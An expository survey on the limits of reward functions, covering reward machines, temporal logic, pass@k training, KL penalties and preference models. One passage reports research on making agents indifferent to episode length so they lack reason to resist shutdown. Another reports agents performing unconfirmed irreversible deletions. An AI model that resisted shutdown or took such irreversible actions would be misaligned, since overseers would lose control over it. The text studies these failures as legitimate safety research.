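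A designer also can't always tell from the action itself whether it is reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes of reversibility. They stress that reversibility depends on whether someone saved the earlier state, who has seen the change and what has happened since. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the starting state exactly but erased the other person's work. As with the sushi, getting back to the start was the wrong goal once somebody else had acted. A designer who controls the tools can make more actions reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that this is the only way to reduce the cost of undoing them.

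Even a correct reward in training doesn't guarantee that the agent will be careful elsewhere, because developers deploy the trained policy, not the grader. Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned a small language model on examples of correct behaviour in a simulated office. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and other irreversible actions in 498 office tasks, and training almost eliminated them. But in 547 tasks in an online shop with unfamiliar tools, such actions rose from 7 before training to 24 after it. The model learned by imitation rather than from a reward, so the experiment tests whether caution transfers, not what a reward can express. When the researchers described each tool's effects in its description and varied the tool names during training, the count was 19, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

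## Richer ways to state an objective and what they cost

Researchers also rank policies with temporal logic, long-run averages, bonuses for random behaviour and rewards with memory. Each of these can produce some rankings that a discounted Markov reward can't. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, which they call formalisms, and determined for every pair whether each can express the other. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can.

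### A map of seventeen formalisms

The results form a diagram in which arrows link each formalism to the ones it can express. Markov rewards are at the bottom, and three common formalisms extend them:

- A *reward machine* is a finite-state machine that follows the agent's steps and switches between Markov reward functions as its own state changes.
- A *regularised objective* adds a term at each step that depends on the policy's action probabilities, as an entropy bonus does. The KL penalty in language-model training is a close relative.
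- A *non-linear function of expected return* applies some function $f$ to $J(\pi)$ after the averaging.

Two other ways to state an objective can each express some objectives that Markov rewards cannot, but not all those that Markov rewards can. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) combines statements about single steps using operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is true or false of a whole infinite trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula. *Limit-average reward* scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

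| Formalism | A ranking it can't produce | A formalism that can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward machine | Never leaving a room first, all policies that might leave tied below | LTL |
| LTL | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in an environment without chance | Markov reward |
| Limit-average reward | One of two routes above the other, when both end in the same place forever | Markov reward |
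| Regularised objective | "Use each action once" | Reward machine |
| Non-linear function of expected return | Policies that eventually take all three available actions above those that don't | LTL |

Subramani and colleagues say that each of these five formalisms can express rankings that none of the other four can. Their proofs compare two formalisms at a time and show that each can express a ranking the other can't. But that ranking sometimes changes from pair to pair, so the proofs don't always identify one that all four others fail to express.

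### The agent that must never leave

For the ranking in the table's first row, suppose the agent starts in a room and at each step either stays or leaves for good. The designer ranks "always stay" above every policy that has a positive chance of leaving at each step, and ranks all those policies equally.

The LTL formula "never outside" produces this ranking. An agent that always stays in the room satisfies it with probability 1. An agent that leaves with probability one in a thousand at each step will eventually leave, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. A limit-average reward of 1 for each step in the room gives the same scores, because a finite stay followed by infinite time outside averages to 0.

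A discounted reward can't rank "always stay" above every policy that might leave while ranking those policies equally. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for each step in the room, always staying has value 10, leaving with probability 0.001 at each step has value 9.91, and leaving at once has value 1. Under any discounted Markov reward, a policy's value approaches that of always staying as its chance of leaving shrinks to zero. So if all the policies that might leave have the same value, "always stay" must have that value too. A discounted reward machine has the same problem, however much memory it has, because distant steps add little to the value.

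The obstacle here is that Subramani and colleagues require a discount below 1. Without discounting, a Markov reward of −1 for leaving gives "always stay" a total of 0 and every other policy an expected total of −1, as the designer wanted.

Also, few designers are likely to want this ranking. An agent that leaves with probability one in a billion at each step has a 99.9999% chance of staying for its first thousand steps, yet it ranks no higher than an agent that leaves immediately. The discounted reward at least ranks "always stay" first, with near-misses close behind.

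### Non-linear functions of expected return

A non-linear function of the expected return can express the XOR task without memory. In the version that Subramani and colleagues use, the agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and alternates between them forever. Suppose a Markov reward gives 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$ and for $a_2$ in $s_1$, and −1 for the other two choices. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected returns are 10 for $\pi_{12}$, −10 for $\pi_{21}$ and 0 for both $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$. Taking the absolute value gives the two acceptable policies, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, a score of 10 each and leaves the other two at 0.

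This solution drops the scalar restriction, because the designer ranks policies by a function of an expected value rather than by the expected value itself. Regularisation doesn't help with the same task. For a deterministic policy, a term that depends on action probabilities amounts to an extra reward for each action, so the original contradiction returns.

Non-linear functions of the expected return fail when behaviour that meets the objective has the same expected return as behaviour that doesn't. Suppose there is one state and three actions, with rewards 0, 0.4 and 1, and the designer wants the agent to take each action eventually. An agent that always takes the middle action averages 0.4 per step. So does an agent that takes the three actions with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Every function of the expected return therefore gives them the same score, although only the second agent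 does the task. Other choices of reward produce similar ties.

### The top of the diagram

A function of trajectories can assign any number to each complete trajectory, and it ranks policies by the expected value of that number. This covers reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward. Functions of the occupancy measure are more expressive and also cover regularised objectives and non-linear functions of expected return.

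Some of the equivalences in the diagram depend on mathematical tricks. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that the expected value of $f(G)$, where $G$ is an ordinary discounted return, can match any function of trajectories. The designer picks a very small discount factor so that the return encodes the whole trajectory. If there are ten possible transitions with rewards 0 to 9 and $\gamma = 0.01$, a trajectory that begins with transitions 3, 1 and 4 has a return that begins 3.0104. Each trajectory has its own return, which $f$ can decode. But a standard computer number holds about sixteen digits, so it could record only about the first eight steps. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that finite precision undermines this equivalence in practice.

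Subramani and colleagues prove that some lexicographic rankings can't be expressed by scalar Markov rewards, or by any function that gives each policy a real number. Suppose policies are ranked first by the probability $p$ of a safe action at the first step, with ties broken by the probability of a useful action at the next. Policies with the same $p$ can differ in usefulness, so each $p$ needs a range of scores. These ranges can't overlap, because a policy with a higher $p$ always ranks higher. Every range contains a fraction, so each $p$ between 0 and 1 would need a different fraction. That is impossible because fractions are countable, so there are too few of them to match every real number between 0 and 1.

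Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general, though they don't analyse tractability. Their method for turning a function of the occupancy measure into a multi-objective problem needs a separate reward for every possible transition, so an environment with ten states and three actions needs 300 rewards.

When only finitely many trajectories are possible, a designer needs to go beyond functions of trajectories only to express rankings of trajectory lotteries that violate continuity or independence, such as those that impose a limit on average risk.

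The diagram covers only stationary policies. The negative results still hold for policies with memory, but some of the positive ones don't. For example, a reward machine can rank an agent that picks its first action by coin toss and then switches actions above one that picks the same way and then repeats its action, even though their occupancy measures are equal.

### Adding memory to the state

A reward machine for the XOR task needs three states: "no action yet", "last action was $a_1$" and "last action was $a_2$". It gives the history-based reward described earlier, which is 1 for each action that differs from the previous one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ each have a value of 9, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$ each have a value of 0, and an agent that tosses a coin at every step has a value of 4.5.

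To train an agent with this machine, the designer combines each of the two environment states with each of the three machine states, which makes six pairs. The reward is Markov on these pairs, so ordinary algorithms apply. Some risk-averse methods similarly add the total reward so far to the state.

The agent has to observe the machine's state as well as the environment's. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) criticises an earlier system that hid the machine's state from the agent. The same action in the same environment state could then earn different rewards for no reason the agent could see.

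The main drawback is size, because the number of combined states is the number of environment states times the number of machine states. Translating an LTL formula into a machine can be much worse. Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) point out in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* that the worst case is double-exponential in the number of basic statements in the formula. For example, $2^{2^n}$ is 256 at $n = 3$ and over four billion at $n = 5$.

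Some tasks need more memory than any finite machine has. Suppose an agent must run one errand any number of times and then another exactly as often. A machine with 100 states must treat at least two of the counts from 0 to 100 as the same. A designer can set a maximum count, but Brozovich and colleagues needed 137 machine states to count to 15. Combined with their grid of 100 squares, that makes 13,700 states.

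Donnelly and colleagues write rewards in a language with variables. The language can express a rule such as "after moving north some distance, move south by the same distance" without listing the distances. The description is short, but the machine it describes may have infinitely many states, so the learner has to generalise across them.

### A reward that makes random choice optimal

Memory in the reward can also lead an agent to randomise. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Elliott Thornley and colleagues want agents that have no preference about how long an episode lasts, and so no reason to resist being shut down. Their agents collect coins on small grids and can press a button that delays the end of the episode. The aim is for an agent to choose at random between the possible episode lengths and to collect coins effectively whichever it chooses. No Markov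 reward makes this random choice the only optimal one.

Thornley and colleagues group episodes into a series and reduce the reward for lengths the agent has already chosen. In episode $i$ of the series, the agent's reward is

$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $c$ is the value of the coins it collects and $m$ is the most it could have collected in an episode of that length. The number of earlier episodes with the same length is $n$, the number of available lengths is $k$, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer episodes, which offer more coins.

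In a series of two episodes with two available lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, an agent that always collects as much as it can earns a total of 1.95 by choosing the same length twice and 2.05 by choosing each length once. An agent that can't remember its previous episode can't deliberately alternate, so the best it can do is choose each length with probability one half. This gives it the highest chance of one episode of each length and an average total of 2.00. In the grid experiments, agents trained with this reward learned both to randomise and to collect coins effectively.

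This is consistent with the earlier result that a scalar reward can't favour a mixture over each of its parts. Tossing a coin in every episode can produce one episode of each length, which a mixture of "always short" and "always long" never does. The reward favours variety across the series. An agent that remembered its earlier choices would do better by alternating, so the benefit of randomness depends on what the agent can remember as well as on the reward.

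### Training on formal specifications

A logical specification is usually true or false of a whole run, so an agent that keeps failing learns little from its score. Much recent work therefore translates specifications into rewards that also measure partial progress, but the translation can change the objective.

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) represents tasks as trees. Each leaf contains a temporal-logic formula such as "reach A" or "avoid C", and the branches combine the leaves into sequences, alternatives or requirements such as "at least three of these five". The tree assigns each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the specification and larger the wider the margin. The reward at each step is mainly the change in this score, much like the history-based reward built from changes in utility. Extra terms penalise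 continuing safety violations and reward progress on parallel subtasks.

In a deterministic environment where success with a positive net score is possible from every starting state, a policy that maximises this reward always meets the specification. In a random environment, it might not. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that one policy always succeeds with a margin of 0.1, while another succeeds 90% of the time with a margin of 1 and otherwise fails, scoring about 0. The second policy has the higher average score, about 0.9, although it fails one time in ten. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this gap, which makes the reward the wrong objective for a designer who cares only about the chance of success.

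A specification can also be correct but too vague to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a set of nine rooms by way of a middle region. Part of that region is a trap with no way out, so an agent can complete the first half of the task and be unable to finish the rest. The paper's program examines sampled runs, finds the step that keeps failing and tightens the specification, in this case by excluding the trap. It can also add waypoints or alternative routes. Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, but the reverse needn't hold, so the program may rule out behaviour the designer would have accepted.

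Brozovich and colleagues train a neural network instead of building a machine. The network reads the agent's history and predicts whether the agent will satisfy the specification, and its internal features serve as the agent's memory. In principle, a good enough predictor must distinguish the states of the underlying machine if different states lead to different chances of success. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, a simple classifier could recover the machine's state from these features more than 99% of the time.

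On the counting task, four of five training runs reached nine repetitions of each errand, and the fifth got stuck at one. A method that used the 137-state machine reached two repetitions. Two standard algorithms whose networks had memory but no separate predictor reached about one.

That success also depended on changing the objective. The researchers weighted each run by $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the number of repetitions, and set $\beta$ to 10. Before normalisation, a run with two repetitions counted about 22,000 times as much as a run with one. With $\beta = 1$, the agents never got past one repetition. This weighting amounts to maximising an exponential function of the count, which favours gambles on a high count over a reliable moderate one. It helped the agents discover longer sequences, but in a task where long attempts often fail, it could also teach them to take risks that lower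 the average count.

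## What changes when a language model is scored on whole responses

A reward machine needs extra memory because the environment's state doesn't record what the agent has done. A language model's state does, because it consists of the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict text and then post-train it, often by reinforcement learning on a score for each complete response. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons. Because the state includes the whole response by the time it is scored, the Markov restriction mostly stops mattering, but the scalar restriction still applies.

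### Text as a tree

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes post-training as an MDP in which the language model produces one token, a word or word fragment, at each step. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, and the score for the response usually comes at that last step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness is in the model's choices, and that the discount is commonly 1 because responses have finite length.

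Since the model only adds tokens, two different sequences of choices never lead to the same text. The possible texts form a tree, with the prompt as the root and the complete responses as the leaves. Each state contains its whole history, so every reward that depends on the history is also a Markov reward.

Scoring whole responses removes the XOR problem. Suppose a response has two tokens, each A or B, and the designer wants each letter used once. The texts "A" and "B" are different states, so the designer can express the task with a reward of 1 for B after A and for A after B, and 0 otherwise. More generally, the designer can give 1 to every response in any set of acceptable responses to a prompt, and 0 to the rest.

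Concave functions of the return also become expressible. Suppose a summary earns a point for each important fact it includes, and the designer wants the total score to be the square root of the number of points. The text so far shows how many facts the summary already contains, so the first fact can earn 1 and the fourth $\sqrt4 - \sqrt3 \approx 0.27$. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception to their theorem on concave returns for tree-shaped environments. They set it aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and because the resulting reward would not induce the same behaviour in a different one. Neither reason applies to plain text generation, where the transition rule is known and never changes.

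### Is it still reinforcement learning?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this MDP is degenerate. Its states are lists of past actions and its only reward comes at the end, so it amounts to a contextual bandit, a problem with a single decision. The prompt is the context, and each possible response is an option. On this view, it is even clearer why the Markov restriction has no effect, since a single decision has no earlier steps that the reward could depend on.

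Samineni and colleagues' criticism is mainly about learning. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt, compares their scores and gives every token in a response the same credit. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, GRPO reduces to supervised training on the model's own answers, weighted by whether a checker accepted them. In their tests on arithmetic problems, this simpler method performed about as well as GRPO. They also argue that giving every token equal credit encourages longer responses. None of this limits how a reward can rank responses.

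A more practical objection is that a full history is a poor state to learn from. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained two small networks on a combination lock with ten positions, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The network that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one that saw a list of its past actions still hadn't learned it after 800,000. They then post-trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on logic puzzles, showing it either the current board or the sequence of moves.

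| Puzzle | Success with move history | Success with current board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 2.5% | 76.1% |
| Futoshiki (a number grid with inequalities) | 0.2% | 75.0% |

The compact state is much easier to learn from, but it brings back the Markov restriction, because a reward computed only from the board can't depend on how the agent reached it. This doesn't matter for a puzzle, where only the solution counts, but it would for a task with rules about the route.

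### When the transcript leaves something out

The tree argument needs a state that contains everything relevant, but in at least four common situations the model or the grader has only part of that information.

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) defines the state as the contents of this window, and notes that the latest token alone would not be a Markov state because it lacks the history. Once a conversation outgrows the window, the window also lacks part of the history. Two conversations that began differently can then have identical windows, so their branches merge. If the task depends on the lost text, the XOR argument applies again.

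Tools cause difficulty when they have hidden state. A designer can append a tool's output to the text, just as the environment appends each new user message in Yuan and Xie's formulation of longer conversations. Transitions become random, but each transcript still has only one history. In code debugging, however, Yuan and Xie note that an agent may see only the changes it has proposed and not the resulting code. If a colleague has edited another file in the meantime, the same transcript can end with a working program or a broken one. A score computed from the transcript must be the same in both cases, but a grader that runs the program's tests can distinguish them.

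Some graders see too little of a conversation to score it properly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues remark that developers usually optimise human feedback one turn at a time. Suppose an assistant has two turns and should ask a clarifying question in exactly one of them. If the grader sees only the current reply, this is the XOR task again, with the two turns in place of the two states. A grader that reads both turns can check that exactly one contains a question.

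The same problem rules out some goals that span conversations. Suppose two users describe the same need in different words, and the designer wants the model to recommend the same product, A or B, to both. Because each conversation is scored separately, the two prompts correspond to the two states, and the two consistent policies can't both beat the two inconsistent ones. The designer could get consistency by rewarding A in both conversations, but that would fix the choice of product in advance. To reward consistency itself, the grader would have to compare the two conversations.

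### An average over responses

Even a grader that sees everything relevant in a response leaves the scalar restriction in place. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the expected score is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

which is linear in the output probabilities, just as a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure.

Pass@$k$, a standard measure of success in mathematics and programming, is not linear in this way. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ independently sampled responses is correct, which is what matters if someone can check several attempts and keep one that works. For example, two prompts might be equally common, each with one correct and one wrong response.

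| Model | Success rate on each prompt | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Value under a per-response reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First specialist | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $v_1$ |
| Second specialist | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $v_2$ |
| Generalist | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | $(v_1 + v_2)/2$ |

The generalist fails a prompt only when both samples are wrong, which happens a quarter of the time, so its pass@2 is 0.75. But its value under any per-response reward is the average of the specialists' values, so no such reward ranks it above both specialists.

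Suppose a system tosses a coin once to choose a specialist, then draws both samples from that specialist. Each single response has the same probability as under the generalist, but the system's pass@2 is only 0.5. The difference comes from how the two samples are related, which a reward that scores one response at a time cannot measure.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement between pass@$k$ and pass@1 to averaging over prompts. On a single prompt with success rate $p$, pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises whenever $p$ does, so both measures rank models identically. Their averages over several prompts can rank models differently because a small improvement in $p$ raises pass@$k$ by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that improvement. With $k = 2$, this factor is 1.8 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.2 for one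 that it solves 90% of the time. The imbalance grows rapidly with $k$. *RSPO* (2025) notes that a model with a success rate of one half fails ten attempts in a row less than once in a thousand times, so further improvement on that prompt barely raises pass@10.

With graded scores, the average score and the average best-of-two score can rank two models differently, even on one prompt. A model that always scores 0.6 has a higher average than one that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. But if we draw two samples from each model and keep the better one, the second model averages 0.75 and the first still averages 0.6.

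A model that solved every prompt every time would come first on both measures, so a designer who could reach that optimum would lose nothing by using the ordinary reward. But training produces imperfect models, which the two measures can rank differently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write that training on checkable answers often improves pass@1 while making pass@$k$ worse.

A scalar reward can express pass@$K$ if it scores a set of $K$ responses together. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines such a reward, which is 1 if any response in the set is correct and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is pass@$K$.

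Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, turn this into a training method. They sample $n$ responses to a prompt and compute each response's reward from the results of all $n$. With $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, a correct response always earns 0.5. A wrong response earns 0.17 if one of the other three is correct and 0.5 if all three are. In the latter case every pair contains a correct response, so the method does not favour the correct responses over the wrong one.

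On a mathematics benchmark, training for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised Gemma 2 9B's pass@8 from 37.1% to 42.6% but lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. Barakat and colleagues attribute such losses to all prompts sharing the same parameters. Training for pass@$k$ puts more weight on hard prompts, and an update that helps with those can make the model worse on other prompts.

### Why an expected score favours uniform output

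Designers sometimes want variety for its own sake, for example in a tool that suggests story ideas or candidate molecules, but an expected score gives no credit for it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if one response has the highest score, the optimal model produces only that response. A perfectly accurate reward wouldn't help, because the best story idea would get the same score each time the model repeated it. If several responses tie for the highest score, every mixture of them is optimal, but so is producing only one of them.

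Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, add that training tends to break such ties. In their idealised model of learning, the push towards an outcome is proportional to its current probability times its advantage over the average score. If two outcomes are equally good and score above average, the likelier one therefore increases its lead. This requires the model to still produce some worse outcome. If every possible outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and their equation predicts no change, so they slightly overstate the result when they call the collapse unavoidable even with equal rewards.

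The proposed remedy divides the reward for each outcome by how often the model currently produces it. The model's probabilities then become proportional to the original rewards, so outcomes with rewards of 1, 1 and 2 end up with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. This works because the divided reward depends on the model's current probabilities as well as on the response. The resulting updates increase $\sum_o r(o) \ln p(o)$, a non-linear function of the output distribution, where $r(o)$ is the original reward for outcome $o$ and $p(o)$ is its probability.

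### The KL penalty and its optimum

Developers often change the objective in another way, by adding a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the reference model it started from. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference distribution and $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, the KL divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

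The optimum has a simple form. Reweight the reference distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To check that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into $F$ cancels the reference distribution and leaves

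$$F(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$. It is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the optimum is unique. Korbak and colleagues use this identity to argue that such training approximates a target distribution, and that calling it reinforcement learning adds little. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses it to measure how far any other model falls short of the optimum, which is $\beta$ times that model's divergence from $\pi^*$.

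The calculation also runs backwards. Choose any target distribution $q$ that gives a positive probability to every response the reference model can produce, and set

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Reweighting the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives exactly $q$, so every such distribution is the unique optimum of some reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the same rearrangement to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It also showed that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

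With a KL penalty, a reward can make randomised behaviour uniquely optimal, which a reward alone cannot do. Suppose the reference model recommends product A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the designer wants an even split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a reward of −0.047 for A and 0.092 for B.

| Policy | Expected reward | Objective with KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | −0.047 | −0.069 |
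| Always B | 0.092 | −0.069 |
| Even split | 0.022 | 0 |

The even split scores highest only because of the penalty. Without it, the same rewards would make "always B" the best policy and put the even split halfway between the other two. The penalty is non-linear in the output probabilities, which is why Subramani and colleagues list regularised objectives separately from Markov rewards.

The penalty also prevents some policies from being optimal. If the reference model gives every response a positive probability, so does the optimal policy, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for a similar setting. No finite reward can therefore make "always A" exactly optimal, although singling out one deterministic policy is the easiest task for a plain reward. As with the earlier construction for a single policy, the designer has to know the right behaviour, here the probability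 of every response, before writing down the reward.

### Does the penalty preserve variety?

A positive probability can still be tiny. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum itself is often narrow, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose diversity. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses is their ratio in the reference model times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. With $\beta = 0.001$, which the paper gives as an example of weak regularisation, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, as they often are when a checker only marks answers right or wrong, the ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$, so if A and B are both correct, A remains four times as likely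 as B.

They propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. For A and B to be equally likely in the example, B must earn $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.139$ more than A, which is the gap between the two rewards in the table. This method requires much less knowledge than specifying a full target distribution, because the designer only has to identify the good responses and look up their reference probabilities. In their experiments, the method increased diversity without lowering quality.

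A stronger penalty is a cruder remedy because it preserves whatever the reference model does, including its mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested it on a language model with half a billion parameters. On one task, where the reference model already gave varied solutions, $\beta = 0.3$ kept the diversity score at 0.93 and pass@8 at 0.83. On a mathematical task, the same setting limited pass@8 to 0.21, while a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions reached 0.82.

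Some developers leave the penalty out. Samineni and colleagues drop it from their analysis, citing evidence that it has little effect on performance when the algorithm already limits the size of each update. Without it, the objective is again just an expected score, with the limits that follow from linearity.

### A prohibition with a finite penalty

The formula for the optimum also shows how far a reward can enforce "never say this". Suppose the reference model gives a forbidden response to some prompt with probability 0.01. The forbidden response has a reward of −1, every other response has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal probability of the forbidden response is

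$$\frac{0.01 \times e^{-1/0.1}}{0.99 + 0.01 \times e^{-1/0.1}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in 2.2 million. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression for correct answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that starts out right 99% of the time ends up wrong once in 2.2 million attempts.

| Reward of the forbidden response | $\beta$ | Optimal frequency, about one in |
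| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 1 | 270 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 2.2 million |
| −2 | 0.1 | 48 billion |
| −1, plus 0.5 because users find it helpful | 0.1 | 15,000 |

The frequency of the forbidden response falls exponentially as the penalty grows, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. Without the KL term, a penalty large enough to make the forbidden response score below the best alternative removes it from the optimum, just as a large enough weight on safety does in a finite environment. The last row may matter more in practice. The forbidden response becomes about 150 times as frequent when it also earns some reward for helpfulness, because the two scores are combined into a single number and the helpfulness reward offsets part of the penalty.

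Korbak and colleagues suggest defining the target distribution directly when a rule is absolute. For a chatbot that must never curse, they multiply the reference probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse and by 1 otherwise, then rescale. Their formula swaps the two cases, but their explanation makes the intention clear. This corresponds to an infinite penalty for cursing. A developer can sample exactly from the target by drawing responses from the reference model until one contains no curse. The rule is then as reliable as the program that detects curses, however the model was trained.

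### Training that misses the optimum

At the exact optimum, the model gives the forbidden response once in 2.2 million times. If a trained model gives it once in a thousand times, the finite penalty doesn't explain that rate, but several other failures could.

Learning slows as the penalized response gets rarer. If training samples eight responses per prompt, a response with probability 0.01 appears in about 8% of the groups. Once its probability has fallen to 0.0001, it appears in fewer than one group in a thousand, so the penalty seldom applies. Training will probably stop long before the probability falls to one in 2.2 million, unless the model learns to avoid the response from related examples.

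The scores may also be wrong, because a checker has a loophole or because a reward model has averaged over raters who disagreed. And the model may receive prompts unlike those in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* derives its limit only for training prompts, and the optimum for one prompt gives no information about how the model will answer another. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on one can undo progress on another, as Barakat and colleagues found.

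The opposite problem arises when the designer wants a response that the reference model almost never gives, such as the proof of a hard theorem. A reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else expresses that goal perfectly, but the learner still has to find a proof. Yuan and Xie cite a lower bound on the number of samples this takes. It grows with the smaller of two quantities: how many times more likely a response is under the optimal policy than under the reference model, and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the second quantity is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. Weakening the KL penalty lets the optimum move further from the reference model, but finding that optimum can then take many more samples.

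## Human judgments that no single score can reproduce

Developers train a reward model on raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Even if the model's score can depend on the whole response, a single number often can't reproduce those choices.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$ and sets the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

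$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

The formula assumes that a response has the same score whatever its competitor, so the percentages for some pairs determine those for others. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the formula requires 69% to prefer A to C. If only 60% prefer A to C, no scores match all three percentages, but scores of 2, 1 and 0 still put the responses in the order that majorities prefer. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) also distinguishes preferences that scores can order but not match exactly from preferences that have no consistent order.

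A wrong order is more serious than a wrong percentage, and it can have three causes. The pooled judgments may form a cycle, the fitting method may average out a disagreement that contains no cycle, or the scoring function may be too simple to represent a consistent ranking.

### A majority cycle

Suppose three raters rank three responses from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A score that agreed with every majority would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. The majority preference is intransitive, although each rater's own ranking is transitive. Giving the reward more memory doesn't help, because the reward is still a scalar. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts a 50% preference in every pair, although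 67% of the raters prefer one response to the other.

This example is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair of responses ties, some score agrees with every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. Checking groups of three responses is enough, because any longer cycle implies a cycle of three.

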